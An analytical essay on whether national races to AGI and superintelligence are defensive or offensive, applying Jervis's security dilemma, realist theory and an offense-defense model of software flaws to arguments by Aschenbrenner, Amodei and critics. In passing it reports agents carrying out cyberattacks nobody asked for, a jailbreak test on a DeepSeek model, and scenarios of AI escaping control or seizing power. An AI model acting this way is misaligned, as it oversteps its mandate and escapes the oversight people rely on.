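# National security motives for racing to AGI: defensive or offensive?

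## What would make a race to advanced AI defensive or offensive?

The national security case for building advanced artificial intelligence quickly is that a rival might otherwise build it first and use it to threaten or dominate everyone else. For the United States, that rival is usually China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how a narrative of racing has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program", and President Donald Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Supporters tend to present such an effort as self-protection, but whether it is defensive depends largely on what "defensive" means.

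A race could aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and the two could benefit a country in different ways. AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case inventing it first would matter less. With superintelligence, the hope or fear is a sudden jump in military power.

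The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of that jump a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition of it as a lead sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage only if the leap were both extremely fast, since rivals could match a gradual improvement, and able to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate is not at anyone's mercy.

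An AI race is a competition in which each party speeds up development because it wants the benefits of reaching advanced AI first or fears what will happen if a rival does. Mateusz observes that for years people used the phrase without specifying whether they meant ordinary economic competition or a contest for world domination, and that the argument for racing toward domination became prominent only in 2024. A government can want its companies to lead in AI without wanting a decisive strategic advantage.

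### Motive, capability and use

People who argue about such a race often conflate three questions: why a state wants the technology, what the technology can do, and what the state does with it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis gives a case in which the answers differ. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy for a defensive purpose, keeping its shipping lanes open. But a fleet of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, and the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could hold their colonies and trade hostage. The fleet gave Britain a means of coercion even if its ministers wanted only safe shipping, and the fleet's power did not prove that they wanted a war.

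A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, whereas a dominance-seeking state would prefer winning even if it were already safe. Either kind of state may sincerely claim to be protecting itself.

### The security dilemma

Jervis used the British fleet to illustrate the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so they respond in kind. A householder can bar the windows or move to a safer street without alarming the neighbors. States have a harder time because no higher authority enforces their promises and much of what protects a state also lets it hurt others. So two governments that want only to keep what they have can end up arming against each other.

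Governments can misread each other's intentions. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson to confirm that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and added that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Jervis treats this as a characteristic error. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful assumes that everyone else knows it too, so it takes a rival's objection as proof that the rival has aggressive intentions. Governments can also make the reverse error, which can do more harm. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

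The dilemma is sharper the more a state stands to lose by holding back when its rival does not. Jervis recalls the American dispute over a crash program to develop the hydrogen bomb, then called "the super". Opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The current argument for racing to superintelligence is nearly the same.

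### Four situations, and where AI might belong

Jervis argues that two variables determine when a state must threaten others to protect itself. One is the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given the available technology and resources. He splits it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack, which matters mostly for arms races. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack or to let the other side attack. This matters in crises, because when striking first is an advantage, even a state that wants peace has a reason to start a war.

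The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive arms and policies from defensive ones. A fixed fort is easy to classify because it can protect territory but cannot occupy any. Most weapons are harder to classify, and delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time on the distinction without finding a simple definition. When the difference is visible, security-seeking states can recognize one another, get some warning when a neighbor begins buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban the weapons that attackers need.

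Together the variables give four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": attack is the best protection, and security-seeking states arm and behave like aggressors | The security dilemma operates, but more weakly; security-seeking states can often all be safe |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; security-seeking states can arm differently from aggressors, and aggressors give warning | "Doubly stable": states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

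Jervis was writing about forts, tanks and missiles, so placing AI in his table takes some inference. Those who want to race make assumptions that would put it in the doubly dangerous corner. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* helped spread the argument in 2024, wrote that the states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", in a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote. If he is right, offense has about as large an advantage as it could have, and the same system that protects its owner can disarm everyone else. Even a state that wanted only security would then race, unless it had some assurance that its rivals would not.

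Some critics doubt that offense would have such an advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Jervis treats secure nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for the defense, since a state that attacked would itself be destroyed. If Fearon is right, the nuclear powers could all be fairly safe at once, though states might still misread one another's AI programs. Mateusz also questions whether a decisive strategic advantage is practical in the near term, and warns that two countries could race for one, fail to achieve it, and end up in something like the Cold War nuclear stand-off.

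Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. But they claim that a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, so other states could check whether a country had one. Attacking would still be advantageous, but a security-seeking state could identify itself as such by not having a project. However, inspectors might establish that a project exists without learning what its owner intends to do with the result. Rendall and colleagues are also more pessimistic about measurement in general, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and assessments of its capabilities are often inaccurate.

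What governments believe about the technology may matter as much as whether they are right. Before 1914, European leaders thought the offense had a large advantage, so once war seemed likely they hurried to mobilize first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defense. Jervis thinks the doubly stable world was available to them if they had understood the weapons they had. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI, that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if no such strike were feasible.

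### How much power is enough?

Realists are scholars who explain world politics through competition for power and security among states with no authority above them. They disagree about how much power a government will seek if it wants only safety. Defensive realists think that states want enough power to be safe and can then stop. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, cites the leading defensive realist, Kenneth Waltz, who held that states care most about keeping their current position, rather than gaining as much power as possible.

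Offensive realists think that states seek all the power they can get because they would not be safe with less. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer argues that every great power aims to maximize its share of world power and eventually to dominate the system. He attributes this to the priority states place on survival rather than a love of power. He reasons that a state cannot be certain of another's intentions, especially years from now under unknown leaders, and cannot work out how large a margin of power would be safe. As Snyder summarizes it, the prudent course is to achieve hegemony now if the chance arises and so remove the risk of falling short later.

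Snyder is puzzled that theorists who share most of their assumptions reach such different conclusions. He attributes the difference to Mearsheimer's unstated assumption that great powers value security very highly, much more than states do in Waltz's theory. A defensive realist expects a state to stop seeking more security well short of hegemony, once the next gain is not worth what it would take to get. But Mearsheimer seems to expect each gain in power to make the next one easier to get or more valuable.

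If Mearsheimer is right, we learn very little about where a race leads by calling it "defensive". In his account, great powers seek dominance for defensive reasons. Snyder writes that the conduct of a state that expands for safety's sake may be "virtually indistinguishable from pure aggrandizement". Jervis gives the example of France in 1799, whose government, the Directory, wanted to protect the Republic and keep the Revolution's earlier gains. It sought no new conquests, but it attacked because it concluded that only a military offensive could break up the coalition against it.

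The argument for racing to superintelligence has the same structure. Katzke and Futerman say that it assumes defensive realism, because its advocates want to prevent an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage and do not present hegemony as the purpose. That seems a fair account of the stated motive, but the goal is harder to reconcile with defensive realism. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a decisive strategic advantage is domination by definition. Mearsheimer considered global hegemony virtually impossible except, as Snyder records, for a state able to devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. A superintelligence that defeated nuclear deterrence would put a state in that position. A defensive realist who accepts that premise has to race like an offensive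 one, because Waltz's stopping point disappears when no lead short of a decisive one is enough.

The only way out is for neither side to build the system. A state seeking security should welcome that outcome if it can be sure the other side won't build it either, but a state seeking dominance should not.

### What an observer could look for

Mearsheimer contrasts intentions, which are inside leaders' heads, with capabilities, which are mostly objects one can see and count. AI capabilities, however, are hard to count. A state's conduct still gives some evidence of its motives, but all of that evidence can be read in more than one way.

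The size of the lead a state seeks can suggest whether its motives are defensive or offensive. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack it successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. The equivalent question about AI is whether a government wants to stay level or somewhat ahead, or to gain a lead that would remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. Chamberlain was right to infer aggressive aims from excess arms in Hitler's case, but Jervis warns against making this a rule. A state with an apparently excessive arsenal may only be insecure, in which case it will disarm if others conciliate it and arm further if they confront it. The size of the lead sought is also least informative in the world that racing advocates describe, where a frightened state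 and an ambitious one would both want a decisive lead.

Willingness to accept verified mutual restraint is better evidence of defensive motives, because it requires a state to give up the chance of winning in return for safety. Jervis notes that when states can become secure only by expanding, even those that would gladly forgo expansion in return for guarantees behave like aggressors as long as they have none. Inspection can partly substitute for guarantees by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of trouble, although it cannot ensure that the other side will not turn aggressive later. The test requires a workable offer, because a government that rejects a scheme nobody could verify may simply be careful. A government that is losing the race also has an obvious reason to sign, whatever its motives. If the leading state turns down a workable scheme, the defensive explanation becomes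 much harder to believe.

What a state builds or buys can also indicate its motives. Jervis argues that missile submarines suit a state that is content with deterrence, because they can retaliate after an attack but are of little use for destroying other missile submarines. Destroying those takes anti-submarine weapons, so a security-seeking state could build missile submarines and forgo anti-submarine research. He adds that a navy may still need that research to learn whether its own submarines are safe. By the same reasoning, AI that secures a country's own networks fits a security motive more easily than AI that hunts for a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. A leak-proof missile defense would free its owner to attack without fear of retaliation. Fortifications could serve the same purpose. Hitler built forts on Germany's western border, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted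 that once they were complete and the countries of Central Europe saw that France could not enter German territory, those countries would rethink their foreign policies.

A state's motive can also be inferred from how it reacts when the rival it feared turns out to be weak, or not to be racing. The two schools of realism make opposite predictions here. Waltz holds that states that have balanced against the danger have no further need to accumulate power, while Mearsheimer expects them to become more aggressive, since a marked advantage gives them the capability and the incentive. A government that raced out of fear ought to slow down, or at least explore restraint, when the fear proves mistaken. If it speeds up instead, fear was probably not its main reason. This inference is uncertain because a security-seeking government can also worry about what its rival will become, and Jervis stresses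 that leaders cannot bind their successors. Private companies may also go on building for profit whatever their government has concluded, so a race that outlasts the threat is not always evidence about the state's motive.

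## What is the defensive case for getting there first?

People who want their country to reach advanced AI first seldom set out the argument step by step. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. A hostile or authoritarian state might be the one to build it.
3. That outcome would be grave and hard to reverse.
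4. Staying ahead is the best way to prevent it.

Many advocates also claim that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. This claim does not depend on the others. Someone who doubts that AI will ever let one country dominate the rest could still expect a developer with no close rivals to take more care.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case in order to reject it. They find that it rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not would give a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. Advocates can easily leave the first and last assumptions unstated, but they need both, because there is no urgent reason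 to race if AGI is decades away or no rival is trying to build it quickly.

### Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) makes one of the fullest cases. He expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could take a military through a century of technological progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. If AI systems rapidly improved their own successors, a lead of a few months might be enough.

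Aschenbrenner thought American companies were well ahead in 2024, but he expected China to compete seriously once its leaders grasped what AGI could do. China could build power plants faster than the United States, and it could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American labs. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power, since a robotic army and police force would not stage a coup. He admitted he did not know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) intended, but thought counting on its restraint was reckless given its record.

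He wants the democracies to have a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. If the lead were only two months, he expects the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of China. With two years, it could pause for six months partway through, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise noninterference and share the peaceful benefits if they accepted safety rules and a nonproliferation regime. He models this deal on the bargain that spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting nuclear weapons.

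### How Amodei's argument has changed

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for a democratic lead since at least 2024, but his reason for wanting it has changed. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) called for a coalition of democracies with military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it for his view that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. He wanted to create the lead with export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, and conceded that the plan might be futile.

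Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls for a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company wants the government to close loopholes in the chip controls and stop Chinese labs from training their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). It argues that a large lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, and leverage over Beijing. In a close race, it says, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a U.S. government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest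 in restricting these competitors.

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety measures can keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. But as Bauschard (2026) summarizes the passage in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the CCP. If they slowed more, those projects could pull ahead. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they got through them, could "militarily dominate democracies".

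Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But in May Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months", and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an average gap of about seven months between the best American and Chinese models. If the democracies can slow down only for as long as their lead lasts, a lead of that size is too short to provide the time he wants. They would have to widen it first or persuade China to slow down too, and Amodei wants them to attempt both.

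### From a better model to military dominance

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei only asserts that a Chinese lead would end in military domination. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long.

Different countries can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defense, robotics and the use of AI in factories at the same time. In September 2025 the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the United States still needed a "metric for winning", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). An advantage matters in war only if it works reliably outside tests and is large enough to beat the other side's countermeasures. It may also be brief, since an American company could release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better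 one in October. To turn a better model into a fleet of drones, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories, generate the power and train the units.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have similar doubts. A country with very advanced AI might dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but not one whose systems were a generation behind. A decisive advantage would then require a large lead, which may be hard to gain. Catching up tends to take fewer resources than advancing the frontier, and a country that falls behind can distill the leader's models or steal them. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means resisting the best-resourced state attackers. A desperate rival might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

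The advocates have some good replies. Cyberattacks don't require drone factories, and Anthropic points to its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Bauschard himself says a lead would matter if, for example, it allowed a cyberattack that the other side could not detect or counter. Anthropic adds that a government could deploy a new capability in weeks, and that AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in models would extend to other technologies. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove the industrial bottleneck too, by building more robots and factories.

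However, Anthropic concedes that better models alone are not enough, and that China could make up for weaker ones by adopting AI faster. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators on Anthropic's behalf that China's manufacturing and defense industrial base was more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. Those figures make it harder to believe that a better model would let the United States dominate China, but they also make a Chinese lead in AI look more dangerous, because China already has the factories to turn a better model into drones and ships.

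A few months' head start in hacking is a serious advantage, but it falls far short of world domination. To explain how one could lead to the other, advocates mostly appeal to AI that rapidly improves itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid self-improvement would also make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no country would hold the advantage. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while imagining China's systems as obedient. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would face those risks and could dominate only if they avoided them.

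Anthropic's version of the defensive case may not require a decisive advantage. The company warns that the word "race" can suggest a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest. This is more plausible than one country suddenly dominating, but it also makes falling behind less final, since a country that is behind in 2028 could recover by 2032.

### How bad would a rival's victory be?

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner give a plausible reason why AI could entrench a dictatorship at home. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to watch, arrest and shoot other people, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do much of that work without refusing. To extend such control over other countries, a government would still need the military advantage that critics doubt.

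Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that any opposing state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. But they object that the race could end in catastrophe in other ways, where a catastrophe is something like the death of 100 million people. AI with the wrong goals could seize power. A group in control of obedient AI could misuse it. Fear of a rival's progress could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could bring down one social system after another, or competition could push people to hand power to AI gradually. Solving alignment would deal with only the first of these dangers. Human extinction might also be much worse than domination by a rival. If racing makes extinction sufficiently more likely, a country should not race even if its rival is as bad as it fears.

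Beall (2025) warned in testimony to the House of Representatives that superintelligence could be an existential crisis if "any nation" developed it in today's conditions, though he was particularly worried about a hostile nation. His warning gives his own country a reason to be cautious as well as a reason to hurry.

The argument from national survival also applies to both sides, because a decisive American advantage would threaten the Chinese government for the same reason that a Chinese one would threaten Washington. Advocates respond that democracies would abuse such power less. That may well be true, and it gives third countries a reason to prefer an American victory, but it is a moral argument about who should hold power over others. Aschenbrenner makes this argument carefully, saying he favors democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct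 its mistakes. But he also writes that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power", which would include elected governments.

### Is leading the best way to prevent it?

A country that races to AGI may encourage its rival to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the rival could conclude that it needs AGI for its own protection, or that mutual restraint is no longer possible. In 2025 they saw no AGI race under way yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. People still disagree about whether China is racing. Aschenbrenner's account is compatible with this worry, since he described Chinese leaders as not yet taking AGI seriously. He expected the commercial success of AI to change that in any case.

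Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with payoffs, whose order matters more than their size. For those who favor racing, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. With these payoffs, a country never does worse by racing. The case against racing therefore has to rest either on a country's ability to influence what its rival does, or on extinction being worse than a rival's victory, a possibility the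 payoffs leave out.

They think influence is possible, mainly through agreements with strong verification and enforcement. They also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, but they expect this would only delay progress and worry that it could escalate to war.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the arms reductions of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain dominance over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a treaty would need very strong enforcement and that few concrete proposals exist. They also concede that racing is one of the few options left if nations cannot cooperate and AGI really does offer a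 decisive advantage. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, so the disagreement is mainly about whether China is such a rival.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

A country can get ahead by going faster or by slowing its rival down. Going faster uses up some of the time for safety work that the lead was supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behavior also do little good if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails them. And some of the necessary work is political, such as passing laws and reaching agreements with other countries, and better AI may not speed it up much.

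Export controls partly avoid this objection, because they can widen the lead without making American labs move any faster. Amodei also thinks extra time is more useful now than it was a few years ago. Pausing in 2023 made little sense to him, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the day, whereas they can learn a great deal from today's. If he is right, a country could gain by hurrying early, but only if it later stops.

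Miles Brundage gives reasons to doubt that it will, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. Companies that once held finished models back for months were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage blames competition between companies, and the three he names are all American or American-owned. They were cutting corners while the United States was ahead of China, so the national lead did little to ease the competition between them. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate, which he says will need government support.

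Slowing down may shrink the lead less than he fears. The later ChinaTalk article cites an estimate that America's advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover about half of this through distillation. If American labs held back new models, Chinese labs would have less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's total advantage in computing power at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, enough for research to go 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could therefore slow down somewhat and still keep up. He adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and that a steadier pace might have avoided these delays.

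These estimates are rough, and the one for distillation is based on little evidence. They also depend on China not getting the chips or the models some other way. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation. In that case, better security would protect the lead more than faster research would.

### Kreps's argument for speed

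Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, argues for speed on different grounds. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how capable their rivals' systems are or how their rivals will use them. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, deeply unsure of each other, went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave fewer chances to miscalculate. She also hopes that AGI would make crises easier to manage. It could, for example, simulate how an adversary might interpret a blockade and give both sides similar forecasts to work from.

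This argument supports reaching AGI soon, and it would work as well if the United States and China got there at the same time. It also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results or by tracking computing power. A race gives them reasons to hide that information, and Kreps acknowledges that a country that shared it while its rival did not could be at a disadvantage. She proposes that governments disclose more in small, verifiable steps.

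Her argument also fits badly with the idea that AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, because she treats AGI mainly as a tool for prediction and planning. If the advantage were decisive, a clear view of a rival's progress could frighten a government into attacking before the rival finished. Her argument depends on timing too. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long period to shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, little of that period is left to shorten.

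### Which parts are defensive?

Some of the advocates' goals take nothing from other countries. The United States can guard its models against theft, keep its forces from falling behind and repair its own software before attackers find the flaws. According to Anthropic, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Using a lead to make AI safer is also defensive, and it would benefit China too, since an AI that escaped human control would endanger everyone.

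Chip controls are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. They don't involve invading or disarming anyone, but they work by holding another country back, and the chips they block could serve that country's hospitals as well as its army. A state seeking security might want the controls to keep a margin of safety, but one seeking dominance would want them too.

Other aims require power over other countries. Chhabra asked senators to help "maintain and extend American dominance in AI", along with as large a lead as possible in the sciences and industries that AI could transform. Amodei's September essay also calls for a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A country pursuing that goal would never have a large enough lead to stop. Anthropic also wants democracies to shape the world's rules for AI and to gain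 leverage over Beijing on trade as well as safety. There may be good reasons to want these things, but a country could be safe from attack without them.

Prevention is the hardest part to keep defensive. Building superintelligence first does not stop a rival from building it second. If the technology is as powerful as Aschenbrenner believes, a China that arrived two years later would still be dangerous, unless the United States had by then built reliable defenses or stopped China from finishing. Aschenbrenner plans to stop China from finishing. He wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", and to offer China terms once China knows it cannot win. China would get a guarantee of noninterference, but by then it would have no way to hold the United States to it.

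## Can a lead in AI protect one country without threatening others?

Even if a government wants a lead in AI only for protection, its rivals will find that hard to believe, because a general-purpose model has no purely defensive version. A model that can check a domestic electricity company's software for weaknesses can also check a foreign company's. One that helps scientists design a vaccine may also help them design a pathogen.

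The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compare AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear program occupies a narrow niche, and outsiders can observe the plants it needs. Civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often work in exactly the same way, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

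AI is also harder to count than missiles. The number of chips in a data center gives some idea of how much computing a country can do, but not of how good its models are or what it uses them for. And a government can give a model a new task far faster than it can convert a car factory to make tanks.

AI therefore seems to belong in the half of Jervis's table where offensive and defensive postures look alike. How much a lead threatens other countries then depends on whether the technology helps attackers or defenders more, which may differ between computer networks and nuclear weapons.

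### Who finds the flaw first?

A zero day is a software flaw that the software's developers and users do not know about. Anyone who finds one can report it so that it gets fixed, or keep it for use in an attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview makes both repair and attack easier. Mozilla used it to fix flaws in Firefox, and an intelligence agency could use a similar model to break into a browser.

Many governments and criminal groups probably keep stocks of zero days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which exploited four zero days in Windows. Reporting the flaws would have made American Windows users safer, but it would also have protected Natanz.

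AI will let both sides search harder, and it is not obvious which will gain. Theorists often describe the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat defenses that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and at that ratio $6 million would defeat $2 million of defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border is of little use because an attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as good. They suggest that this is part of why France fell in 1940. The Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in significant part because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the gap.

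Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. Suppose a system has a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero days is:

A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Share of flaws the defender misses | Zero days the attacker can expect |
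|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker gains as both search harder. When both search a lot, the defender finds most of the flaws and leaves the attacker little to exploit. As the defender finds more, the number of flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero day rises slowly at first, then steeply. If there are ten flaws, the attacker must find slightly more than one if the defender finds one, two if the defender finds five, and all ten if the defender finds nine.

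Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. On a front with ten possible points of attack, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker concentrates and needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. If one unit is the largest force that can usefully fit at one point, 1.2 units of the attacking force get through when each side has two units, but none do when each has five. This matters for more than tanks because AI and robotics could greatly increase the number of weapons each side can field. The pattern may hold for defense against drone swarms, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is unlikely to hold for missile defense.

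In the model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort. In 2019 people could still find flaws that automated tools missed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe could not say whether more automation would favor attackers or defenders in the short run. Mythos Preview suggests that the tools have improved enormously since. But even a record month of repairs at Firefox does not show whether attackers' advantage has peaked, because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

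The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. It also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. In practice they do, and defenders would gain a decisive advantage only if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

### A head start for defenders

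A developer with a powerful new model could let the makers of important software use it first to find flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the model raises a side's chance of finding each one from 10% to 80%. If only the defenders have the model, the attackers can expect to find 0.2 zero days (flaws the defenders have missed), compared with 7.2 if only the attackers have it.

The benefit may not last. Once both sides have the model, the attackers can expect 1.6 zero days, up from 0.9 before the model existed. The defenders would be better off than before only if they used their head start to find about nine of the ten flaws and got users to install the repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general model has a single round, so it cannot show how long a head start needs to be.

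Now suppose two rival countries run separate software, each with ten flaws, and only one country has the new model. That country can cut its own exposure from 0.9 zero days to 0.2. If it also searches its rival's software, it can expect to find 7.2 usable flaws there, and the rival cannot tell whether it is searching. If American software companies and allied governments got early access to such a model, they might use it only for repairs, but Chinese officials would still have to consider what American intelligence agencies were doing with it. Excluding China could be sensible, since Chinese agencies might use early access to attack, but it would also leave China exposed for longer.

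Using a lead in AI to find and repair software flaws is less threatening when both countries use the same software and the finder publishes the repairs, because neither country can exploit a flaw once both have repaired it. A country that quietly fixed only its own copies would be safer, but it could still use the flaw to attack others.

A large enough lead could also help in a conventional war. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers a state that could find every intruder in its own military networks while disabling its enemy's communications and targeting. He doubts this is realistic, but thinks such an advantage could make conventional attacks much more effective, at least for a while.

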